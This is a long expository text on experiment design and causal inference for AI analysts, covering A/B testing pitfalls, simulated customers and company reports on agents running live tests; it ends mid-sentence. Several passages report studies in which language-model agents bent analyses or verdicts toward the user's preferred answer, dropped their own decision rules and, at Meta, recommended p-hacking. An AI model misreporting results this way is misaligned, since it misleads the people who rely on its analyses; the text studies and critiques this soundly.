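Significance tests assume that the two groups are comparable, but randomised groups can stop being comparable after assignment, as happened when the analyst of the sign-up form counted only registered users. The group sizes often reveal the problem. Suppose a shop assigns visitors to an old or a new page by coin toss, and its log shows 5,200 people on the old page and 4,800 on the new one. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 16,000 tests. Perhaps the new page crashed on 400 older phones before the log recorded those visits. If none of those 400 people would have bought anything, and 520 people buy in each group, the recorded purchase rate will be 10.8% for the new page and 10% for the old one. An agent should find out what happened to the missing visitors before it interprets the purchases.

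Interference between users can produce a false gain even when no users are missing. If a site has 100 concert tickets to sell and one arm gets a faster page, that arm might buy 60 tickets and the other 40. The agent would report that the faster page raises sales by 50%, but the site would still sell 100 tickets if everyone got the faster page.

Advertising platforms add another problem, which an agent could easily miss because the platforms call the procedure an A/B test. The platform randomly divides users into those who may see advert A and those who may see advert B. Within each group, its algorithm then shows the advert to the people it predicts will respond, and these can be different kinds of people for each advert. Braun and Schwartz (2025) call this divergent delivery in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*.

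| Advert | Keen runners who click | Casual runners who click | Audience the platform chose | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1% | 80% keen, 20% casual | 2.6% |
| B | 4% | 1.5% | 20% keen, 80% casual | 2.0% |

Advert B does better with both kinds of runner, yet A wins the test. An agent that concludes that A has the better message, and puts it on the shop's own website, has made the coupon mistake with data from a supposed experiment. The result is still useful if the shop will keep advertising on the same platform with the same targeting, because A together with its audience gets more clicks.

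### When the user says which answer they want

An agent can make all of these errors without favouring any result. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested what changes when the user has a preference. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The merger gradually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others. A correct analysis that pools all departments and months finds an increase of about 2%. Fourteen models analysed the data for a user who either asked a neutral question, wanted to show that prices had risen, or wanted to show that they had not. A second version of the test relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue, and the two versions produced 2,160 responses in total.

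The neutral question separates ignorance from the influence of the user's wishes. Models did show some ignorance, as very few allowed for the gradual build-up of the effect, which an ideal analysis would have done. But the models that did best on the neutral question often changed their results most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user hoped for none. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same skill may explain both results, since a model that knows more ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring the user's wishes can more easily produce the result the user wants. These models are no longer the leading ones, so it is unclear whether the pattern persists.

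The measure of yielding is the share of the estimate that disappears under pressure:

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

A model that finds 2% when asked neutrally and 0.5% under pressure scores 0.75. The grading counted every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so the score does not distinguish a model that chose a convenient, weaker method from one that calculated 2% and dismissed it as negligible. Some signs suggest that the methods changed too. Models generally used fixed effects, which remove stable differences between hospitals, most often when the question was neutral. The few that allowed for a gradual build-up were mostly leading models whose user wanted an increase, and in that case the more careful method also gives the larger number.

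### A hundred analyses to choose from

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how a preference influences an agent's analysis. They asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, using survey data that human teams had also analysed. All the agents were told to be rigorous, and their instructions differed only in a short paragraph that gave each agent a belief for or against immigration. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

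In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. The two groups' final reports tended to show effects in opposite directions. The average difference was 0.020, or 72% of the difference between human teams with opposing views (0.028). The agents' gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times the human one. A smaller gap of 0.008 in effect size remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes.

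The agents' notes show that causal reasoning played a part in this. Two agents got essentially the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration lowers support. The one with the pro-immigration belief objected that differences between countries probably confounded the estimate, and added controls. The objection was reasonable, but the agent whose belief matched the estimate did not raise it. An agent that understands confounding can therefore still mislead a company if it looks for confounders only when the company does not want the result.

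Readers of the final reports would have had trouble noticing this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with doctoral training in statistics or related fields checked a sample of 40, and most of them passed 78% of those reports.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger study of the same kind, with four models, three data sets and 4,946 runs. They specified in advance which quantity every agent had to estimate. Some agents got a neutral description of the hypothesis, some were told it was plausible or implausible, and some were instructed, mildly or strongly, to look for support for it. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set, between those told it was implausible and those strongly instructed to look for support.

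The largest gap, 66 points, came from the only randomised experiment of the three, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down. Randomisation determined who got the assistance, but the agents could still choose how to clean the data and which model to fit. An experiment therefore gives little protection when the person asking for the analysis pushes for one answer. Bertran and colleagues think the gaps probably differ because some of the underlying effects are stronger than others, so the result does not mean that experiments are easier to manipulate than other data.

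Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a comparatively modest difference. An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected 53% and 57% of the runs with instructions to look for support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. But the instructions still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed. Human analysts disagree even without such instructions. In one study, 29 teams used a data set that Bertran and colleagues later reused to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

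Agents do refuse some requests for positive results. Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex reanalysed the data of four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. They used eight prompts for each paper and ran each combination ten times. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and rejected a direct request for significant results as scientific misconduct. Some other framings weakened these refusals, and the agents then searched systematically through different analyses. The estimates rose more when the research design left more choices to the analyst. On that evidence, a company runs a greater risk of inflated estimates when an agent studies old sales records, which leave almost every choice to the analyst, than when it compares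 two arms on one agreed metric.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

Choosing a convenient analysis at least changes the numbers, which somebody could check. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found that the numbers hardly changed when they told agents to favour results that fitted the hypothesis. They gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each 20 times with a neutral prompt, then repeated the runs with that instruction.

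| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, instructed | Codex, neutral | Codex, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly support the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that conclude it is supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With the neutral prompt, both agents reached conclusions close to those of the human teams, 8 out of 72 of which had declared the hypothesis supported. When given the instruction, Claude Code reversed its usual conclusion even though about three quarters of its estimates still didn't significantly support the hypothesis. Anyone who checked only its regressions would have missed the problem. Human analysts' conclusions don't strictly follow their estimates either. In the original study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

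A stated belief against immigration, without the instruction, had no detectable effect on either agent's estimates or verdicts. This does not necessarily contradict Miao and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Miao's agents had to pick one model out of 100, and part of the bias came from that choice. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models that each agent ran, and they compared one belief with a neutral prompt instead of with its opposite. The two studies also used different language models.

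Balani and Panda isolated the reporting step by giving a model finished statistics to describe. They made up four sets of results: a real effect, an apparent effect caused by a confounder, a thorough test that found no effect, and a study too small to show whether there was one. They paired each set with each of four instructions, including a neutral one, a harshly critical one and one expressing eagerness for good news, and ran each combination 30 times.

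The eager instruction almost never led the model to invent a success. Only five of all 480 responses made a result look better than it was. But when the study was too small to show whether there was an effect, the model given this instruction made a wrong claim every time. It mostly refused to report a positive effect and wrongly described the result as reliable evidence of no effect. A company that read such a report might drop a good idea it had never properly tested. Under harsh criticism, 97% of the responses cast unjustified doubt on the real effect, and 70% misdescribed the small study.

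In 120 attempts, the model never mistook the confounded result for a real one. This is weaker evidence of causal skill than it looks, because the model was given statistics that already showed the effect had failed the check for the confounder. Another language model graded the attempts and may have used a strict definition of a wrong claim.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The standard remedy is to specify the analysis before anyone sees the results. For the coupon, the shop could commit to including 5,000 customers per arm, counting everyone who was assigned, using purchases within 14 days as the only deciding metric, and extending the offer if purchases rise significantly. This rules out choosing among 20 metrics, stopping early and excluding customers after the fact.

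How well this works for agents depends on how much the plan specifies. Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity to estimate, and their agents still disagreed widely. Miao and colleagues did the same, and the gap between opposing beliefs persisted. An agent told to estimate the effect on purchases can still choose which customers to leave out.

An agent may not stick to a decision rule that it wrote itself. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans under the neutral prompt stated when the hypothesis would count as supported, and the agent reported support in none of those 11 runs. When it was told to favour the hypothesis, eight plans contained a rule, and the agent reported support in at least six of those eight runs. In a few runs it openly loosened the standard, and in one it accepted a p-value of 0.10. More often it left the rule out of its plan or did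 not return to it. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under the neutral prompt. The rule should therefore come from someone with no stake in the answer, and a simple program can apply it to the estimate so that the agent doesn't choose the verdict.

Written code constrains an agent far more than a description does. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published estimates. With the original code, both agents matched all of them. With only a description of the methods, they matched about 1% or fewer exactly, and agreed with the published direction and significance for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex). *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), which used 221 tasks from 54 papers, also found that coding agents were becoming reliable at rerunning an analysis when they had its data and code. A company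 can therefore constrain its agent by having the analysis script written and tested on dummy data before the experiment starts. This requires a correct script, and agents in *CAUSALVERIFY* often wrote incorrect ones.

None of these studies randomly assigned agents under pressure to work with or without a locked script, so the case for the remedy is indirect. The evidence is that agents can follow code and that they did damage where they had choices.

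If an agent has already analysed the data freely, the company can check how unusual its result is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which compares a reported result with the results of many other acceptable analyses of the same data. If 1% of those analyses give a result at least as extreme in the same direction, the m-value is 2%, because the share is doubled to cover both directions. For the immigration question, agent runs costing about $100 produced 4,392 acceptable analyses. Of the human teams' reported results, 13.5% had an m-value below 5%, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the teams had picked their analyses at random. One of the results had an m-value of 3% even though it was more than 12 standard errors from zero, which looked overwhelming by the usual standard.

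A result with a low m-value may still be right, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a confounder properly. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents try, and these may differ from the ones people would try. In *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026), AI models repeated an experiment that 164 human teams had done, and the distribution of their results differed from that of the human teams.

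Companies that use a language model to sort customer reviews or label support calls also need to fix the prompt in advance, because otherwise they can adjust it until the labels give the result they want. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the analysis before the next model is released and then running it on that model, so that nobody can tune the prompt on it first.

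An agent with a fixed plan can still explore. If it notices after a test that the coupon seemed to work on customers in one city, it can propose a new test there, with a new random assignment and purchases as the only metric. If the pattern was due to chance, the new test has only a 2.5% probability of producing a significant result in the same direction.

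## Experiments on simulated customers

Every real test takes time and customers, so some companies have begun to test changes on simulated customers first. They give a language model a short description of each customer, called a persona, such as "a 35-year-old who often buys electronics". They randomly assign each persona to one of two versions of a page, ask the model what that customer would do, and use the difference in responses to predict how real people would react. In *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 simulated shopping sessions cost about $2,925, compared with an estimated $100,000 to recruit 1,000 people for a usability study.

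The difference between the two arms is a causal effect on the model's answers. The simulation doesn't test whether people would respond in the same way.

### When a higher price changes more than the price

Suppose a shop and its rival both sell a tub of ice cream for $4, and 60 out of every 100 visitors to the shop buy one. The shop loses 10 buyers for each dollar it adds to its price and gains 8 for each dollar its rival adds. If only the shop raises its price to $6, 40 people buy and revenue stays at $240. But a model given only "the ice cream costs $6" may predict sales as if it were high summer or the shop were in an expensive area, and the rival charged $6 too. It would then predict 56 buyers and revenue of $336, a 40% increase that the shop would not get by raising its price alone.

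Choosing prices at random doesn't prevent confounding in an experiment on simulated customers. In a real experiment, the customers and the rival's price exist before the company draws a price. In a simulation, the model reads the price first and then fills in whatever the prompt left out. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that the model may therefore estimate P(buys | price) instead of the P(buys | do(price)) that the company wants, because it has learned mostly from observational data.

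One study tested simulated customers on 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from free to twice the regular price. When GPT-4o mini was asked to fill in missing details, a higher price led it to give a higher price for a competing product, a higher price at the customer's last purchase and a later expiry date. In a survey of about 1,000 people in the US, the share willing to buy fell steadily as the price rose, whereas the simulated share first rose and then fell. Respondents spent no money, so real sales could differ from both curves.

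### Adding detail or revealing the experiment

Specifying more in the prompt, the obvious fix, can distort the simulated choices. When Gui and Toubia fixed the rival's price at $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than that. Real shoppers often don't know the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it decide the simulated purchases. In another test, they gave the model 14 demographic facts about each person, and the model's estimate of the person's chance of buying was off by 0.225 on average. Adding a score for how hard the person found it to spend money cut the error to 0.097. With 30 facts, the error rose to 0.193.

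Their own remedy, unblinding, is to describe the experiment to the model. The prompt explains that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the experiment. A high price then carries no information about the season or the rival. Unblinding reduced the error for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%.

Unblinding reduced GPT-4o mini's error from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still far too large for setting prices. Training the model on people's answers about other types of product reduced the error to 0.134, and combining this training with unblinding reduced it to 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore came from human data, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. The unblinded prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, so it isn't clear how much of its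 benefit came from revealing the design.

Researchers normally keep participants blind to an experiment's design so that they don't adjust their behaviour to what the experiment seems to be about. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) warn that a model that knows the design may overreact to features of the experiment and so give less realistic answers.

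Newer models still need the experimental design explained to them. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the pricing task with four models, including GPT-5, in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*. They found that describing the experiment was enough to align the models' answers with people's. In games where buyers had to anticipate what others would do, the models also needed guidance on how to reason.

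The problem extends beyond prices. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had simulated users discuss a book or a film with a chatbot that was either positive or negative about it. They then asked the users about things the chatbot could not have changed, such as their race and politics. For most models the answers differed between the two arms, so the arms no longer contained the same people. Adding a few of the users' own answers to their personas often reduced this drift, especially when the questions were closely related to the experiment. Adding general demographic facts sometimes increased it. A company can run the same check by asking its simulated customers how often they shopped last year. If the answers depend on which version of the page they saw, the comparison is confounded.

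### A thousand agents on Amazon's website

Lu and colleagues built AgentA/B, a system that lets simulated customers use a live website. Each agent has a persona and a task, such as finding a smart speaker for under $40, and can search, click on products, apply filters and buy. On Amazon.com, 500 agents saw the usual list of filters, and another 500 saw a shorter list without the filters least related to their search. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

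With the short list, 414 agents bought something, compared with 403 with the full list. Lu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (chi-square = 5.51). But a standard test on those counts gives a statistic of about 0.81 (p ≈ 0.37), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Amazon ran the same comparison on two million real users and found a difference in the same direction. The paper doesn't give the size of that effect, and a random guess would get the direction of a single test right half the time.

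The agents also shopped differently from people. On the existing page, people took about 16 actions per session and agents took 6. Filters accounted for about one in ten of the agents' actions but only one in fifty of people's. The agents may therefore react more strongly than people do when some filters are removed.

### Checking simulations against 67 past tests

A single matching result is weak evidence of accuracy, so Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, compared simulations with 67 past tests of marketing designs at Amazon. For each test, they simulated 1,000 customers, each based on a real participant, and showed every simulated customer both versions. They measured the share who clicked.

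| Measure | Simulation | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the right direction | 70% | 50% |
| Agreed on direction, allowing for how certain each result was | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Led to the same decision (launch, harmful or inconclusive) | 41% | 33% |

The simulations gave some information about the direction of effects, but decisions based on them were barely better than chance, mainly because the simulated customers overreacted. The average error was several times the size of a typical real effect, so a simulation often produced a clear result where the real test had been inconclusive.

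More simulated customers would not solve this. Hut and Masoero divide the error into two parts:

forecast − true effect = (effect on all simulated customers − true effect) + (forecast − effect on all simulated customers)

Adding more simulated customers shrinks the second part but does not change the first, which depends on how well the model imitates people.

To reduce the first part, they had the model predict how often customers had clicked before each test began, and used the known answers to correct its later predictions. The squared error fell by a factor of about 77 on the 16 tests they tried this on. This shows that the correction fixed the exaggeration, but it is weaker evidence that the corrected forecasts can be used to tell good designs from bad ones. Most of the real effects were small, so a forecast of zero for every test might also have had a small error.

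The study covered only marketing designs and clicks, in tests that had already finished. Before a new test, a company doesn't know exactly which customers will enter it. Hut and Masoero also warn that a company that screens ideas on simulated customers could discard some that would help customers the model imitates poorly, such as infrequent shoppers.

A second Amazon study suggests that simulated customers predict test results much better when they see both versions together. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 tests that measured clicks and 20 that measured subscriptions. When each simulated customer rated the versions separately, the simulation predicted the correct direction in 40% of the click tests and 45% of the subscription tests. When customers saw both versions side by side and rated each, the simulation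 was correct in 75% and 80%. Benomar and colleagues think the side-by-side view gives the model a reference point. It may also partially unblind the model, since the model can see exactly what differs between the versions.

These results probably overstate how well the method would do on new tests, because the team left out past tests with unclear outcomes and picked the best question format using the same 40 tests. With the side-by-side ratings, Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, got 60% of the directions right across all 40 tests, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

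### Realistic answers with the wrong effect

Checking that simulated customers buy about as often as real ones is a poor test of whether they can predict an experiment's effects, as Li and Ji (2026) show in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used data from an experiment in 62 countries, in which 59,508 people saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none, and had three small models predict each person's answers. The models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as two standard statistical methods did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. Across countries, accuracy on answers was only weakly correlated with accuracy on effects (0.10).

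When Li and Ji gave the models examples from similar people, the predicted answers improved overall, but the error in the estimated effect increased in eight of nine cases. The models also exaggerated the link between what people believe and what they do, with a correlation of 0.39 in the basic simulation compared with 0.11 among people. A simulated customer who likes a new design may therefore be too likely to buy.

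### When a simulated effect recovers the human one

Simulated answers don't have to match human ones to be useful. Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, treat them as surrogate endpoints. Let W be the version of the page, X the customer's recorded traits, S the simulated outcome and Y the human outcome. Two of the conditions behind the surrogate index, in which ⊥ means "is independent of", then allow a company to work out the human effect:

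- **Surrogacy:** Y ⊥ W | X, S. Once one knows the customer's traits and the simulated answer, the version gives no further information about what the person does.
- **Comparability:** Y ⊥ sample | X, S. The same traits and simulated answer imply the same average human outcome in the new simulation as in the human data used for calibration. Those data must also cover similar combinations of traits and answers.

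The company first uses human data to learn m(X, S), the average human outcome for each combination of traits and simulated answer. It then applies m to the simulated customers:

human effect = E(m(X, S) | W = 1) − E(m(X, S) | W = 0)

For example, suppose past tests show that people buy 12% of the time when their simulated counterpart buys, and 4% of the time when it doesn't. A new page raises the simulated purchase rate from 50% to 70%. The corrected forecast is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8% for the old page and 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% = 9.6% for the new one. The forecast effect is therefore 1.6 percentage points instead of the simulated 20.

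Now suppose the new page also loads slowly on old phones, which lowers human purchases by 2 points but doesn't affect the model. Surrogacy then fails, and the true effect is a loss of 0.4 points. A company can test surrogacy on past experiments by checking whether the corrected forecasts match human outcomes in each arm. If they don't, surrogacy fails, but even if they do, it may not hold for a new kind of change.

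Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 old headline tests from the website Upworthy, in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Question headlines reduced the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's raw predictions recovered only 39% of this effect, even after averaging ten answers per headline to reduce random noise. The two most flexible corrections recovered 62% and 68%. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the corrections removed the bias. These simulations understated the effect they were predicting, whereas Amazon's overstated theirs, so a company can't correct every forecast by reducing it by the same proportion.

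A small trial of the new page on people can correct the forecast. If people buy as often as predicted on the old page but 2 percentage points less often than predicted on the new one, the company subtracts 2 from the predicted effect of 1.6 and gets the true effect of −0.4. This correction removes the bias on average, even if surrogacy fails. But with 1,000 people per page, the margin of error in this example would be more than 2 points in either direction. Because the simulated answers only weakly predict who will buy, the company would need almost as many people as for an ordinary A/B test. Persson and colleagues conclude that tests on simulated customers are "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to justify for truly new ideas, where simulation would save the most.

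### Choosing which ideas to test

Even a rough forecast can help a company decide what to test first. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which 30 would help and 70 would do harm, and its simulation predicts the direction correctly 70% of the time for both kinds. The simulation would predict that 21 of the good ideas and 21 of the bad ones would help. If the company ran real tests on only those 42 ideas instead of all 100, half of the ideas it tested would help, up from 30%, but it would miss nine good ones. If it launched all 42 without testing them, it would launch 21 harmful changes.

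The evidence supports this kind of screening for designs similar to those in past tests, particularly when the expected effects are large. It doesn't support using simulations to set prices, estimate the size of an effect or replace the final test. Simulated results are more likely to mislead an agent that simulates thousands of versions and picks the one with the best score, because that score will partly reflect the simulator's errors. A company can estimate how often its screening discards good ideas by running real tests on a few randomly chosen ideas that the simulation rejected.

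## Company reports on agents in live A/B testing

Several companies now let agents prepare or run tests on real users and have published accounts of this work. The products have huge numbers of users, but in nearly every case the team that built the system also assessed it. Most of these systems work on recommendations, which determine the videos, posts or products each person sees.

### From a pattern in the logs to a live test at YouTube

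Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe two agents that improve the model that ranks videos at YouTube. Both run mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The offline agent proposes changes and tries them on past data, and the online agent picks the most promising ones for tests on real users. Some changes affect how the ranking model learns or how it is built. Others affect its reward, the formula that defines a good outcome for the model, such as a click or a long watch. A reward change goes through these steps:

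1. The offline agent searches user logs for patterns. One sample finding is that "videos that are shared yield higher watch time", which the agent supports by comparing the average watch time of shared and unshared videos.
2. It writes a new reward based on the pattern and trains a ranking model with it.
3. It scores the model on a proxy metric, such as how closely the model's predictions match which videos people watched for a long time.
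4. The online agent reads a journal of past changes and their results, ranks the candidates and starts A/B tests of the best ones.
5. Over days or weeks, it collects results on the measures that YouTube ultimately cares about and adds them to the journal.
6. Engineers review the final results.

A correlation can mislead the agent at the first step. Suppose half of all views come from enthusiasts, who watch for 10 minutes and share 10% of what they watch, and half from casual viewers, who watch for 2 minutes and share 1%. Shared views then last 9.3 minutes on average and unshared views 5.8. If the choice of video doesn't affect how long anyone watches, ranking often-shared videos higher would not increase watch time.

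The pattern could still be useful without being causal. If people share good videos and also watch them for longer, showing more of the often-shared videos may raise watch time even though sharing does not. The agent would make the checklist mistake only if it tried to raise watch time by getting people to share more, for example with a pop-up. For a ranking change, the agent needs to determine whether people watch more when they see an often-shared video instead of the one they would otherwise have seen.

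The A/B test can settle this because random assignment gives both versions of the ranking the same mix of enthusiasts and casual viewers, whereas the proxy score in the third step is another correlation in past data. The offline agent also has instructions to avoid kinds of change that did well on proxies but failed with real users. However, the test measures the effect of the new ranking as a whole, not whether the agent's reason for it was correct. A new reward might win because it favours longer videos, and the agent could then base its next proposal on the wrong explanation.

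### Nine launches and an unknown number of failures

Wang and colleagues report nine launches on two parts of YouTube. For each launch, the table gives the change in a YouTube-wide metric and in a metric for the part of YouTube involved, with 95% intervals.

| Change | Whole of YouTube | Part where it launched |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
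| Training four times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| New model structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refined model structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Adjusted reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
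| Second part: new training algorithm | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Second part: new model structure | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

Six of the nine raised the metric for all of YouTube by a statistically significant amount. Two of the other three were meant to save training time. The third, the refined model structure, helped the part of YouTube where it launched but not YouTube as a whole, perhaps because it drew viewers from other parts. An agent that saw only the results for that part, in the right-hand column, would have counted the change as a clear success.

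The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many candidates failed with real users. If 200 useless changes had gone to live tests, about five would have shown a significant gain by chance. Chance cannot explain the largest gains in the table, such as the 1.10%, but picking the best of many candidates tends to exaggerate the winner's gain. The risk is greatest for the adjusted reward settings, because the agent searched for them using only live results. It found them in two weeks, after engineers had spent months failing to find settings that improved both metrics. A second test on new users would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

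Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' launches with the engineers' launches of the previous six months. On average, the agents' launches did better than 64% of the engineers' on the metric for all of YouTube, and better than 73% on the narrower metric. The comparison includes only successful tests, so it does not show whether the agents or the engineers wasted more tests.

### Shares, saves and replays at Kuaishou

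Kuaishou ran a live test of an idea much like YouTube's sample finding. *AgentX* (2026), a report by the team behind the system of that name, describes agents that propose a change, write the code and judge the A/B test. One agent suggested ranking videos higher if people tended to share, save or replay them, on the theory that these actions show lasting value. In the test, watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to distinguish from chance.

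The agent's explanation was that low-quality bait also gets shared. It then ignored scores below a threshold, varied the signal's weight with user activity, and started from a base score that emphasized watch time more. In the next test, watch time rose by 0.071%. The system then stored the lesson that the signal works better with these limits.

The evidence for that lesson is weak. All three changes were made together, so the test cannot show which of them helped, and the report gives no uncertainty interval for the second result. The threshold also does not fit the explanation. According to the published formula, it removes videos with few shares, saves and replays, so a bait video with many of them would still get a boost. The second version may well be better, but the agent has not shown why, and it will use the stored reason when it designs later changes. Testing the new version with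 one of the three changes removed at a time would begin to show which ones matter.

The AgentX team applies a stricter standard to research on past data. Before training a model, the agent must state what it expects to see inside the model if its explanation is right. In one case, it added a component meant to control how much of each input passes through. The model's accuracy score rose by 0.0003, but the component's output stayed near zero throughout training, so it could not have worked as intended. The system did not record the gain as a success. After a one-line fix, the component worked and the score rose by 0.0022. A shop's agent could apply the same rule to a delivery banner by checking that customers saw the banner before crediting it with a rise in sales.

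### Ninety failures in a hundred live tests

AgentX's report is one of the few that include the number of failures. In three weeks, the system produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 went to live tests, and 10 did well enough to launch. In a separate study of changes to the ranking model, 22 candidates did well enough on past data to go to a live test. Five had positive results, and two of them qualified for launch.

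If 90 of the 100 tested ideas did nothing, about two of them would show a significant gain by chance. AgentX also requires a minimum effect size and checks that a change does not make guardrail metrics much worse, so the number of false gains is probably lower. Most of the ten gains are therefore likely to be real, although chance may have exaggerated their size.

The AgentX team argues that the main obstacle is the testing platform rather than the quality of the agent's ideas. Of the 268 ideas that failed review, 64.7% needed a setting that another experiment was already using, and only 1.2% failed because the hypothesis was weak or too risky. But the team gave each rejected idea only one reason, the first that applied from a fixed list, and weak hypotheses came near the end of that list. The team therefore counted a weak idea that also needed a setting already in use as a platform problem.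 Another 90 ideas got past these obstacles but did not do well enough with real users to launch.

### What fixed code prevents at Meta

The agent that Daley and colleagues built at Meta only helps employees with their own experiments. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but fixed code computes every number it reports.

An employee can, for example, ask for a report every morning on a test's progress. The model looks up which days have data and requests their results. The code rejects dates outside the test and skips days that the platform has excluded. The model must also retrieve data integrity checks. A template then blocks the report until every section is complete and every table and figure comes from an approved tool.

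The agent has 97 skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of task. Of these, 52 help establish whether a result can be trusted, for example by checking that users were assigned properly. Employees mostly want something simpler. Of their requests, 65% are for fetching results or diagnostic checks, 15% are about metrics, 8% are for exports, 7% are for troubleshooting and 5% are about general concepts.

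Fixed code protects against errors like those in *CAUSALVERIFY*, where agents wrote programs that ran without trouble but gave the wrong effect. Daley and colleagues' agent was correct noticeably less often when it worked without such code, drafting answers for an internal forum with no template to fill in and no results to cite.

But correct code can still be used to answer a misleading question. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as leaving out days with unfavourable results. The prompt "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" sometimes led it to do this. A four-week test contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods, and each gives a useless change another chance to look significant, as the 20 metrics did for the button colour. Meta's code would compute all 22 p-values correctly, but the employee could still present the lowest one as a success.

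Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or periods, exclusions that someone proposed after seeing the results, and extensions of a running test. Daley and colleagues do not report how many sessions had these problems or whether the audits have reduced them. By the time of an audit, the employee has already seen the favourable number. A stronger safeguard would be code that requires every launch decision to follow a plan the team registered before the test.

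Other systems divide the work similarly. In *CORAL* (2026), a language model proposes changes to a recommendation system, while an optimiser and guardrails keep them within a budget. PILOT, another industrial system, uses fixed code even for the statistical decisions, as well as for permissions and updates to each experiment's official record.

### How a lucky result becomes the new baseline

Fixed code can also apply a bad rule consistently. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, describe a system that develops recommendation models for DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. Agents debate ideas and write the code, and the system trains each new model and scores it on past data. Engineers then choose which models go to an A/B test. Before that, a program sorts each result into one of three categories:

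- **DISCARD:** the gain is too small, or a guardrail metric has fallen too far.
- **PACK:** the gain is modest, so the system saves the change but does not build on it.
- **KEEP:** the gain reaches a threshold, so the changed model becomes the baseline for later experiments.

A single run is enough to mark a change KEEP. If a useless change gets a lucky result, it stays in the baseline, and the next lucky result adds another. Zhang and colleagues call this the KEEP ratchet, because the recorded score can only go up.

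Suppose an agent tries 800 changes, none of which has any effect. It re-measures the baseline each time, and the measured differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0005. It keeps every change with a measured gain of at least 0.001, which is two standard deviations. The expected number of accepted changes is

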